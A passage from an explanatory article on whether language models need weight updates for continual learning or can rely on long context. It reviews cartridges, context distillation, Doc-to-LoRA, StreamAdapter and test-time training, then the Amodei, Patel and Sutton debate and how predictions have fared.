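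Their alternative is to train a much smaller cache, which they call a cartridge. They freeze the model and create keys and values for $p$ imaginary tokens in every layer, where $p$ is far smaller than the length of the text. They then adjust these keys and values by gradient descent. On questions about patients' medical records, accuracy was 29.9% with random starting values and 55.3% with starting values taken from the first $p$ tokens of the text.

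When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cartridge to predict the text itself, it memorised the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model answered other kinds of question badly. They therefore had the model read short pieces of the text and hold conversations with itself about them, using prompts that asked for things like summaries, questions and practical uses. They then trained the cartridge so that the model's predictions in these conversations when using the cartridge matched its predictions with the piece of text in context.

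Across the tests, the cartridges matched the quality of ordinary prompting with 38.6 times less memory on average. A cartridge also let Llama 8B, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, use a 484,000-token version of the Kalamang textbook. With the cartridge, the model scored 11 points higher in translation than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its prompt, and about the same as with a 60,000-token selection made by hand. If vocabulary drives these scores, as Aycock and colleagues found, part of the 11-point gain may come from words that appear only later in the book.

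The researchers could also load two separately trained cartridges together and ask questions that needed both documents. But training one that performed as well as ordinary prompting took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors, so the method is worthwhile only for texts that people ask about many times.

### Training a model to match itself

The method that Eyuboglu and colleagues used to train their cartridges is called context distillation, and it can also change the weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the text $c$ in its prompt. Another copy, the student, gets only the question $x$. Training changes the student's weights $\theta_c$ until its answers $y$ are as probable as the teacher's:

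$$\min_{\theta_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\ln \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, c)}{p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights, and the average runs over many questions and over answers drawn from the teacher. Suppose a handbook gives Friday's closing time as four o'clock. With the handbook, the model gives "four" a probability of 0.9 and "five" 0.1. Without it, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is then

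$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15,$$

and it reaches zero when the student also gives "four" a probability of 0.9. Because the student never sees the handbook, this avoids the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues found, in which having the news in the prompt kept the weights from learning it.

Choosing the questions is the hard part. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) distilled short passages into the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, storing each passage in the small added matrices of a LoRA, and then asked the model about them. The table gives its scores as a percentage of its score with the passage in the prompt.

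| Method | Score | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation with 20 generated questions | 50.6 | 129 |
| Distillation with 50 generated questions | 60.1 | 312 |
| Distillation with 100 generated questions | 65.0 | 631 |
| Distillation with the test question itself | 98.8 | 9 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6 | 0.09 |

The fourth row shows that the small matrices can hold the answer, so most of the loss in the first three rows comes from training on the wrong questions. The method in that row can't be used in practice, since nobody knows the question in advance.

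### Networks that write the update

Doc-to-LoRA, in the last row, is fast because it uses a second network, a hypernetwork, trained to do the distillation. The hypernetwork takes a document's activations in the frozen model as input and outputs the matrices directly. It was trained on about 3.2 million texts with questions about them, but this slow step happens once instead of for every document.

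The hypernetwork handles a long document in pieces, producing matrices for each piece and stacking them. It learnt to store a four-digit number from texts of at most 256 tokens, but it could also do so from a text of about 40,000 tokens, five times the context window of the model that had to answer.

Ordinary questions about long documents were harder. On three sets of these questions, the model kept 86%, 48% and 53% of the score it got with the document in its prompt. The 86% is relative to a low baseline, since the model scored only 0.34 out of 1 on that set with the document in its prompt.

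Muhtar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *StreamAdapter*, start from the cache instead. They took the idea from the research that describes context as a kind of change to the weights. Their network divides the cache into chunks of 128 tokens, condenses each into a summary $S_i$ and combines the summaries in order:

$$h_i = \alpha_i h_{i-1} + S_i, \qquad W' = W + W_1 h^\top W_2$$

$W$ is an existing weight matrix, $h$ is the final value of $h_i$, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned in training. The number $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the earlier chunks is kept. At a neutral setting, a chunk's contribution halves every 16 chunks, or about 2,000 tokens.

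On six tasks that StreamAdapter had not trained on, Llama 3 8B averaged 66.3% without demonstrations, 68.7% with ten in the prompt and 69.2% with StreamAdapter. The gain over prompting was small, and StreamAdapter still kept a few demonstrations in the prompt. With the much smaller TinyLlama, StreamAdapter did worse than ordinary prompting on new tasks when it converted 90% or more of the demonstrations into weights.

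### Taking gradient steps while reading

In test-time training, the model takes gradient steps on its input. The most developed version for language is TTT-E2E, which Tandon, Dalal and colleagues introduced in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, so the model has to keep any information from earlier tokens in its weights.

The inner loop runs while the model reads. The model predicts each token as usual. After every batch of $b = 1{,}000$ tokens, it takes a gradient step on its own prediction errors:

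$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, and $W_i$ denotes the weights after batch $i$. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 128 steps. The attention window must be at least as long as a batch, because the weights contain no information about the current batch until it ends.

The outer loop takes place beforehand, during training. Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that predict well as they are. The outer loop looks for starting weights $W_0$ that predict well while the inner loop keeps changing them, so it minimises

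$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \ell_t(W_{i-1}),$$

where $T$ is the length of the text. Each $W_{i-1}$ depends on $W_0$ through the earlier steps, so training has to compute gradients of gradients. RL² had a similar outer loop, but its inner loop changed only activations.

Gradient steps help much more when the outer loop has set the starting weights. In a tiny network with no attention, they hardly helped from ordinary starting weights, but with starting weights from the outer loop, the same network predicted text almost as well as one with full attention.

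In the main experiments, Tandon and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E had a lower loss than a transformer with full attention and processed the text 2.7 times as fast. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* (2026), a blog post by two members of the team, reports a 35-fold speed-up at 2 million tokens. But training TTT-E2E on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length at which most training happens, took 3.4 times as long as training with full attention.

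Most of TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention comes from the early part of the text, and it is already ahead in the first thousand tokens, before it has taken a gradient step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because its weights can specialise in the next batch, whereas fixed weights have to suit the whole text. The advantage therefore doesn't show that TTT-E2E learns more from a document than full attention does. A model with the same 8,000-token attention but no gradient steps had the highest loss of all the methods at 128,000 tokens, which is better evidence that TTT-E2E learns from the text.

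### What the gradient steps don't keep

The same models also had to find a pass-key hidden in a long text. The table gives their accuracy in percent and, in the last column, the share of the text that the short attention window covers.

| Length in tokens | Full attention | Short window, no updates | TTT-E2E | Share of text in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16,000 | 100 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
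| 32,000 | 100 | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| 64,000 | 100 | 13 | 13 | 12.5 |
| 128,000 | 99 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

TTT-E2E's accuracy follows the last column almost exactly. It seems to have found the key only when the key was still inside the window, so the updated weights contributed practically nothing to finding it. The weights must hold some information about the earlier text, because the loss improved, but they don't hold an arbitrary number that appeared once. A shop that needs to know its current stock would be better off keeping the numbers in a file.

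Choosing which parts of the context to train on may help. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model first picks out relevant passages and takes gradient steps only on those. The paper concludes that this selection is a key part of making test-time training work.

TTT-E2E also keeps nothing between sessions by itself, since each new document starts from $W_0$. Someone would have to save the updated layers and load them the next time.

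### Memories that update at different rates

Google's Titans, from late 2024, and its 2025 follow-up, Nested Learning, build small trainable memories into the network. Tandon and colleagues explain that each memory learns to reproduce a token's value $v$ from its key $k$, by taking gradient steps on the loss

$$\lVert g(k; W) - v \rVert^2.$$

Here $g$ is a small network with weights $W$. A standard cache would store the pair itself. TTT-E2E instead trains on next-token prediction, which gave a slightly lower loss than a key-value memory in a comparison at 760 million parameters (2.805 against 2.818).

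Nested Learning also gives the parts of a model different update rates. For example, one part might change every thousand tokens and another every hundred thousand. The faster part could adapt to the current conversation while the slower part kept information that stays true for longer.

In mid-2025, Eyuboglu and colleagues objected that designs like Titans need training from scratch, had not been tested on large models and did worse than attention at recall. In the pass-key results, a memory of this type scored only 1% at 128,000 tokens, which supports the last point.

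### Catastrophic forgetting

Russin and colleagues' network lost much of what it had learnt about category A when it went on to train on category B. A small gradient step on new material changes the loss on old material by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

A training step that lowers the loss on new data also lowers the loss on old data if the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions, but raises it if they point in opposing directions. Nothing in the new data corrects this rise, and repeated increases over many steps can cause catastrophic forgetting.

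Eyuboglu and colleagues stored the same document in either a cartridge or a LoRA, then tested the model on MMLU, a set of exam questions unrelated to the document. Accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the LoRA grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, but only to 54.3% as the cartridge grew from 0.15 to 0.96 GB. A LoRA affects how the model processes every token, whereas the model can give a cartridge little or no attention.

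The loss in this experiment was reversible because the original weights were frozen, so removing the LoRA would restore the original model. Full fine-tuning can be reversed only if someone has kept a copy of the original weights.

Doc-to-LoRA caused similar interference. When the stored document was just the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the model scored 0.096 on unrelated questions, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in its prompt. Ordinary distillation did not cause this drop. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the drop occurred because their network was trained only on questions about the stored document, and that adding unrelated questions to the training would help.

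Muhtar and colleagues report forgetting in a LoRA that they trained on five tasks and tested on six others, but their results are weak evidence of it. Llama 3 8B lost only 0.2 points on the six new tasks, and a larger model, Phi-3 Medium, gained 2.

Developers can partly protect earlier learning by mixing old data into the new training. TTT-E2E updates only the feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of its layers, and each of those layers also has a second, frozen feed-forward block to help protect what the model learnt in pretraining.

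### Why users still share the same weights

A server can read each weight from memory once and use it for many users' tokens at the same time. If every user had different weights, the server would lose most of this saving. Storage would also be a problem, because a million copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would take up 140 million GB.

Small updates take much less storage, but Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that serving a different LoRA to each user requires special software, whereas servers already manage a separate cache for each user. TTT-E2E's storage needs are in between. In its 760-million-parameter version, 88 million parameters change, which takes about 176 MB per user at 2 bytes each.

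Fixed weights are also easier to test. A provider can examine one model before release, but if the weights changed with every user, there would be versions that nobody had examined. Research on emergent misalignment shows that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. If the updates went into shared weights, one user's private information could reach others. It is also harder to remove a single fact from the weights than to delete a note.

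For these reasons, products in late 2026 mostly keep text. Codex and Cursor use compaction, ChatGPT has had saved memories since 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Code loads a file of project notes at the start of a session. Servers commonly reuse the cache when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, but this only saves computation. Some providers sell fine-tuning, but a customer has to start it as a separate job.

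In early October 2026, Context Language Models had been published for only a week, although they run on existing commercial models. Cartridges, StreamAdapter, Doc-to-LoRA and TTT-E2E are research methods, and their published tests used models of at most 14 billion parameters. No major provider is publicly known to update a model's weights for each user during a conversation.

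## Could a long enough context replace continual learning?

If a model's weights aren't updated for each user, whatever it learns on the job has to stay in its context window or in saved text. Some researchers think this will be enough once windows are longer and models use them better. Others think a system with fixed weights can't learn a job over time as a person does. Their usual example is an employee who is of little use at first but very valuable after six months.

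### Amodei's case for context

Dario Amodei defended the first view when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He places in-context learning between short-term and long-term human learning, and compares it to learning on the job, but "a little weaker". He says a million tokens could amount to days of human learning, since a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

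In his view, pretraining and reinforcement learning give a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and the context supplies the details of a particular job. He thinks this combination may be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a large number of AI systems at the level of leading experts, though he isn't sure. Longer contexts would let the model learn more on the job, and he regards lengthening them as an engineering problem.

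Amodei's main example is programming. A new programmer may need six months to understand a large codebase, while a model reads the code into its context and starts work. He said that the model's lack of experience at a company isn't among the main complaints he sees about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase is already a written record of the work. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and little of that is written down. Amodei answered that a capable model could watch the old interviews, study the history of edits, read what viewers write online and question the staff. If he is right, much of what looks like slow learning is gathering information, which a model can do quickly. But a history of edits often doesn't show why an editor cut a scene.

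Even in programming, the evidence was mixed. Patel cited a study from the previous year in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and estimated the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20%. Neither figure isolates the effect of reading a codebase into context.

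### Notes and frequent new models

A more modest version of the case assumes that nobody finds a good way to update weights during use. Instead, after each task, the model writes brief notes, such as "The company wants its emails in German", which stay in every later context. It also writes detailed documentation to disk and looks it up when necessary.

Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the model keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day, they take 500 days. Before the space runs out, the developer releases a better model, which is given the notes and shortens them. The notes contain what is specific to one workplace, while each new model improves general ability. If a new model came out every day, the result would be hard to distinguish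 from continual learning.

New models arrive often. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and by early December Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. With three months between models, the notes in this example would have to stay below about 5,500 tokens a day. But a newer model isn't always better at a given job. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5.

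Writing good notes is a harder problem, because the model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't know. Developers could train this skill by giving the notes to a new copy and rewarding the model for how well the copy does, with a penalty for longer notes. Some of the copy's tasks should be unrelated to the notes, so that the copy learns when to ignore them. This scheme is only a sketch, but the playbooks of Shao and colleagues improved through a similar cycle of writing and testing.

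In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill at all. He imagines a music school where each student tries the saxophone once, writes down what went wrong and hands the instrument to someone who has never played. The comparison is convincing for skills that depend on many small adjustments, but less so for office work where newcomers mostly lack information.

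In 2025, Patel complained that a model picks up his writing style after a few corrected paragraphs and loses it when the session ends. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that the problem was how Patel used his tools. Mowshowitz is probably right about writing style, since Patel could save the corrected paragraphs and put them in the next prompt as demonstrations.

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* compares systems that simply keep their experience in context with systems that use dedicated memory software. Its 301 tasks form six sequences, each with a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, that a system can work out from earlier tasks and use in later ones. The systems that simply kept their experience in context did better. The agents often relied too much on their latest observation or failed to reuse what they had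 found.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain context came first, with an average reward of 0.196 at a cost of $30.43. In Claude Code, the same model earned 0.185 and cost $38.60. Its gain, a score meant to separate learning from existing ability, was 0.241 in both setups. These results favour relying on context, as Amodei does, over relying on notes, at least for sequences short enough to fit in the window.

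### How many tokens is a year of experience?

Whether six months of work could fit in a window depends on how the record represents the work. Epoch AI gives two estimates. For a screen recording, it assumes 250 tokens per image and two images a second, or 500 tokens a second. A million tokens then lasts

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{250 \times 2} = 2{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about half an hour.

The other estimate covers only text. Epoch assumes a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks in words for six hours at 125 words a minute. The thinking comes to 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. The table applies both rates to different windows.

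| Window in tokens | Screen recording | Reading and inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 35 million | 19 hours | About a year |
| 10 billion | 231 days | About 270 years |

The 231 days in the last row correspond to Epoch's "eight months" and count all 24 hours of each day. Ten billion tokens would cover nearly 700 eight-hour days, or almost three years of work.

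A screen recording of a working day takes 144 times as many tokens as a text record of it, so the choice between them affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. The frame rate also matters a lot. At one image every ten seconds, a million tokens would last 11 hours. That rate might be enough to capture the work of someone filling in forms, but it would miss most of what a video editor does.

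The estimate for text leaves out everything a worker sees or hears. It also assumes a person's speed of thought, but a model doing the job would fill the window with its own reasoning. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes 60,000 tokens in 20 minutes. The 35 million figure is therefore closer to a lower bound, unless the software discards old reasoning.

Epoch estimates that six months would take about 18 million tokens as text, many times what leading models accept. The context windows that companies offer have not kept growing at the rate Epoch reported, 30-fold a year, which would take them from a million to ten billion tokens in 2.7 years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that the older Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about 2 million tokens, and several leading models of 2026 still have windows of about a million. Models have, however, become better at using their windows.

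Memory is one obstacle, since a cache for ten billion tokens would take up about 3,300 terabytes at Llama 3 70B's 0.33 MB per token. Epoch itself points out that companies would also need new infrastructure to record the work. Even a complete record would help only if the model still performed well over a context that long, and models often don't.

### Patel's case for changing the weights

Patel accepts that models learn within a session, and he acknowledges the argument that if six months of experience fit in the window, nobody would need to change the weights. One of his objections is that this learning is then wasted. He estimates that 30 to 50% of an AI company's computation goes to serving users. During that work a model learns how real organisations operate and what mistakes it makes in them, but none of this improves the model. He compares it to a brilliant graduate student who gets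 endless case studies but is never allowed an internship. A cache that grew with every user's experience would soon be too big to store, so he concludes that developers have to compress the lessons into the weights.

This is a good argument for sharing lessons between users, but it doesn't show that one agent in one job needs new weights. Developers could train their next model on records of such work where customers permit it, which would add the lessons to the weights every few months.

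Patel also argues that some kinds of work can't be replayed for training. To train a model in programming, developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and reward those that succeed. They can't send a thousand agents through the checkout of a real online shop, because the shop would block them. With a lot of labour, developers can build copies of websites, but they can't copy an election, a court case or a new business. The outcome may take years, and nobody can rerun the events with one decision changed.

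AI companies hope that training on many short, repeatable tasks will produce a general ability to learn in such situations. Amodei compares this to the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when training on a broad sample of the web made models generalise in a way that training on narrower text had not. He recalls an early model that continued a list of house sizes and prices by doing a rough linear regression.

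Patel isn't convinced that skill at short tasks will extend to long ones. He cites Amodei's remark that performance may fall when a model trained on short contexts has to work with long ones, though he admits that he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was talking about the number of tokens in the input, and a model could handle a very long input well and still plan badly over a year. To answer the question, developers would need to train models on tasks of increasing length and measure success on tasks much longer than any in training.

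The difficulty of replaying events also affects learning in weights. A model that runs one election campaign gets one outcome, whether it stores the lesson in its weights or its context. When experience is scarce, the method that learns more from each example has the advantage, and at present that is usually learning in context. Patel recognises this problem, noting that Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from use, but all users share the same model, which learns from more than 400 million requests a day. No single user generates close to enough data for that kind of training.

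### Can fixed weights imitate years of learning?

A more general objection is that no context would be long enough. Suppose a program learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch by updating its weights over a million steps. Researchers could train a transformer to predict the program's moves throughout this process, as Algorithm Distillation did with simpler learners, and then freeze the transformer's weights. According to the objection, the frozen transformer would not keep improving as the program did.

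1. Long learning produces new concepts as well as new facts, and later concepts build on earlier ones. Twenty years in a career change how a person thinks, and a set of notes could not do the same for a 15-year-old.
2. Such learners get there through a very long series of changes to their own weights or synapses.
3. A frozen transformer can't change its weights, so it has to represent the learner's progress in its activations.
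4. Training brings the transformer as close to the learner as some fixed set of weights allows. No fixed set comes close to reproducing millions of updates to a different large network, with its own design and its own rule for learning.
5. A frozen transformer therefore can't replace long learning, whatever the length of its context.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. The fourth is also plausible, and it allows for short stretches of learning, such as the few gradient steps that von Oswald and colleagues' networks carried out in one forward pass. A model that reasons in writing can take more steps, but it could not feasibly copy the whole process this way. If the game-playing program had a million weights and the model wrote one token per weight after every update, a million updates would take a trillion tokens.

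However, the conclusion follows only if a model must imitate the original learner to become as good. Two learners can reach the same result in very different ways. Gradient descent may need thousands of steps to solve a regression problem that least squares solves in one. GPT-6 Astra learnt the games in ARC-AGI-3 within a session, without anything like a million updates to its weights. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that for some kinds of knowledge there is no shortcut that a frozen model could use.

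One sceptical thought experiment puts a large textbook in a model's context, on a science completely unlike anything in its training data. The sceptic thinks the model could not understand the field, criticise it or add to it, and that a longer window would not help because the whole textbook is already in context. In a more extreme version, a data centre full of AI experts has no contact with the outside world for a hundred years. Human experts in that position would come up with new sciences and philosophies. The sceptic thinks language models with frozen weights might match them over a minute but not over a century.

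These cases clarify the claim but don't prove it. The closest existing test is *CL-bench*, but its strict scoring makes it hard to tell a failure of understanding from an oversight. Its contexts are also far shorter than a textbook, and even its fictional legal systems resemble real ones.

### Too little room or too few hypotheses?

In-context learning may have a limit that a longer context cannot remove. On the Bayesian account, examples can only shift probability among hypotheses that the model can already represent. Suppose the right hypothesis starts with odds of one to $10^{30}$ against its rivals. If each observation is twice as probable under the right hypothesis as under the rivals, a hundred observations bring the odds to slightly better than even, so a longer context would help. But if the right hypothesis starts with a probability of zero, because nothing the weights can compute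 corresponds to it, no amount of data can raise that probability.

Sceptics put a wholly new science in the second category. An intermediate possibility is that ideas close to the training data are easy to reach in context, while the further away an idea is, the more evidence it takes and the more likely it is that the model can't reach it at all. If so, a model could learn some of the new field in context, have that part trained into its weights, and then reach ideas that had been out of range.

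Both sides can cite the small regression networks of Raventós and colleagues. The networks had a limited range of hypotheses, but training them on more tasks before freezing their weights widened that range.

### Sutton and Javed's big world

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, wants to replace the current approach. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel summarises Sutton's position as being that language models can't learn on the job, that no amount of scaling will change that, and that a system that could learn on the job would need no separate training phase. In 2026 Sutton founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* sets out their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore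 always approximate, and the agent has to keep correcting it.

That is a good reason to doubt that training before release could ever be complete. But a context also changes with experience, so the hypothesis favours updating the weights only if a context can't hold enough or can't support the right kind of change, and both points are disputed.

Oak Lab's approach is almost the opposite of a long context. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. An agent that learns this way wouldn't need more memory as it gained experience, but it also couldn't go back to an event it had misunderstood. The company says it aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, but it hasn't achieved this yet.

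Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units so that a network stays able to learn. Staying able to learn is a different problem from keeping what has already been learnt, so the claim needs further evidence.

Sutton also doesn't support simply fine-tuning today's models more often. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". In his later thoughts on the interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel sees learning by imitation and learning from experience as continuous, so he disagrees that developers have to choose between them. In his view, a language model could be the starting point for an agent that learns from its own work.

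### Using both

A hybrid system could learn quickly in context and move the useful part of what it learned into the weights from time to time. Patel favours on-policy self-distillation for this. Like the context distillation of Eyuboglu and colleagues, it trains a model without the session's record to match a copy that has it. But here the model without the record makes its own attempt at a task, and training compares the two models' probabilities at every token of that attempt, which gives much more feedback than a single reward at the end. The method works less well after a mistake, because the rest of the attempt then contains text that the copy with the record would never have produced.

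A hybrid of this kind relies on in-context learning to produce the lesson, so if a model can't understand a new science from its context, there is nothing to distil. Repeating the cycle might solve this by extending the model's range a little each time, but every update also risks overwriting something the model learned earlier. Sceptics can also point out that the improvement would then come from changing the weights, which they said was necessary.

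Patel also suggests "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its work and practises in it. His precedent is EfficientZero, a program that could probably beat a human novice at an Atari game after each had played for two hours. It played through dozens of simulated steps for every real one. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and Patel calls the idea speculative.

Epoch suggests that models could use idle time to reorganise what is in a very long context, or to store it in a trained cache such as a cartridge. A cartridge is trained by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed, so it doesn't clearly count as either long context or continual learning.

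### What is a matter of words and what a test could settle

Some of the disagreement is about the word "learning". Transformer uses it only for changes to the weights, so by its definition no experiment could show a context window replacing learning. Epoch's broader definition covers any way of acquiring knowledge over time and acting on it. Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because he thinks "all learning is continual."

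We can call external memory learning without settling what an agent can do with it. Suppose someone tells an agent their favourite colour, and the agent saves it in a database and answers correctly a year later. By a functional definition, the agent has learnt something. The same agent might one day store the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. A sceptic can accept that this is learning and still ask whether the agent could have come up with the ideas in those textbooks, or could build on them.

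That second question is empirical. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) lists context, external memory and weights as three places where a system could store what it learns, and recommends measuring improvement the same way for all three. For the employee example, testers could give three copies of one model the same six months of records from a real job. One copy would have the full record in context, another would have only notes, and the third would have weights trained on the record. All three would then do the seventh month's work. If the first copy did as well as the third, context would be a substitute for weight updates in that job.

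The textbook argument is harder to test because it is hard to find a science unlike anything in the training data. Researchers could get around this by training a large model only on text from before 1900, then putting a modern textbook on relativity in its context. Because the model could repeat passages without understanding them, they would have to test whether it could solve unfamiliar problems and find errors planted in the book. If it failed, they could train the same model on the textbook and test it again. Success after training would suggest that the weights had to change. A second failure would suggest that the model was too weak to learn the material either way.

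### How the predictions have fared

*Transformer* collected several predictions about continual learning. In June 2025, Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within the next few years. That August, Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way".

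| Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025: not solved within the next few years | Holding so far |
| Douglas: solved satisfactorily in 2026 | Not met if it requires lasting changes to the weights in use; arguable if notes and long contexts count |
| Amodei, February 2026: a good chance of a solution within one or two years | Open until February 2028 |
| Amodei, February 2026: about even odds that within one to three years an AI matches a video editor with six months' experience | Open until February 2029 |
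| Patel, June 2026: a possible picture of late 2027, with AIs that work alongside a user for a week and then distil what they learnt | Open |

Douglas's prediction is hard to judge because there is no agreed test for "satisfying". Models became much better during 2026 at learning within a session, and products save notes between sessions. But no public evidence from 2026 shows a model getting steadily better at one company's work over six months. Patel still thinks the weights have to change, but he seems more optimistic about late 2027 than he was in his 2025 forecast.

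In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel also estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped altogether. He thought more training data would change little as long as models couldn't build up context on the job. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI disagreed, arguing that developers only need to keep scaling current systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz took a position in between, saying that models without continual learning could still transform the economy.

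Investors and researchers still consider continual learning an unsolved and valuable problem. In February, Fortune (2026) described several new companies pursuing it, including Adaption Labs and Core Automation, whose founder had just left OpenAI. But the existence of these companies isn't evidence that updating a model's weights is the solution.

The most recent technical claim dates from late November. Stephen Downes (2026) thinks *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* may come to be seen as a turning point. Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion parameters a damaged version of itself, and it repaired the fault by adjusting its own weights. Larger models did this better. But a repair has a known target, the performance of the undamaged model. An agent in a new job has no such target, and the harder problem is working out which of the week's experiences should change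 the weights at all.
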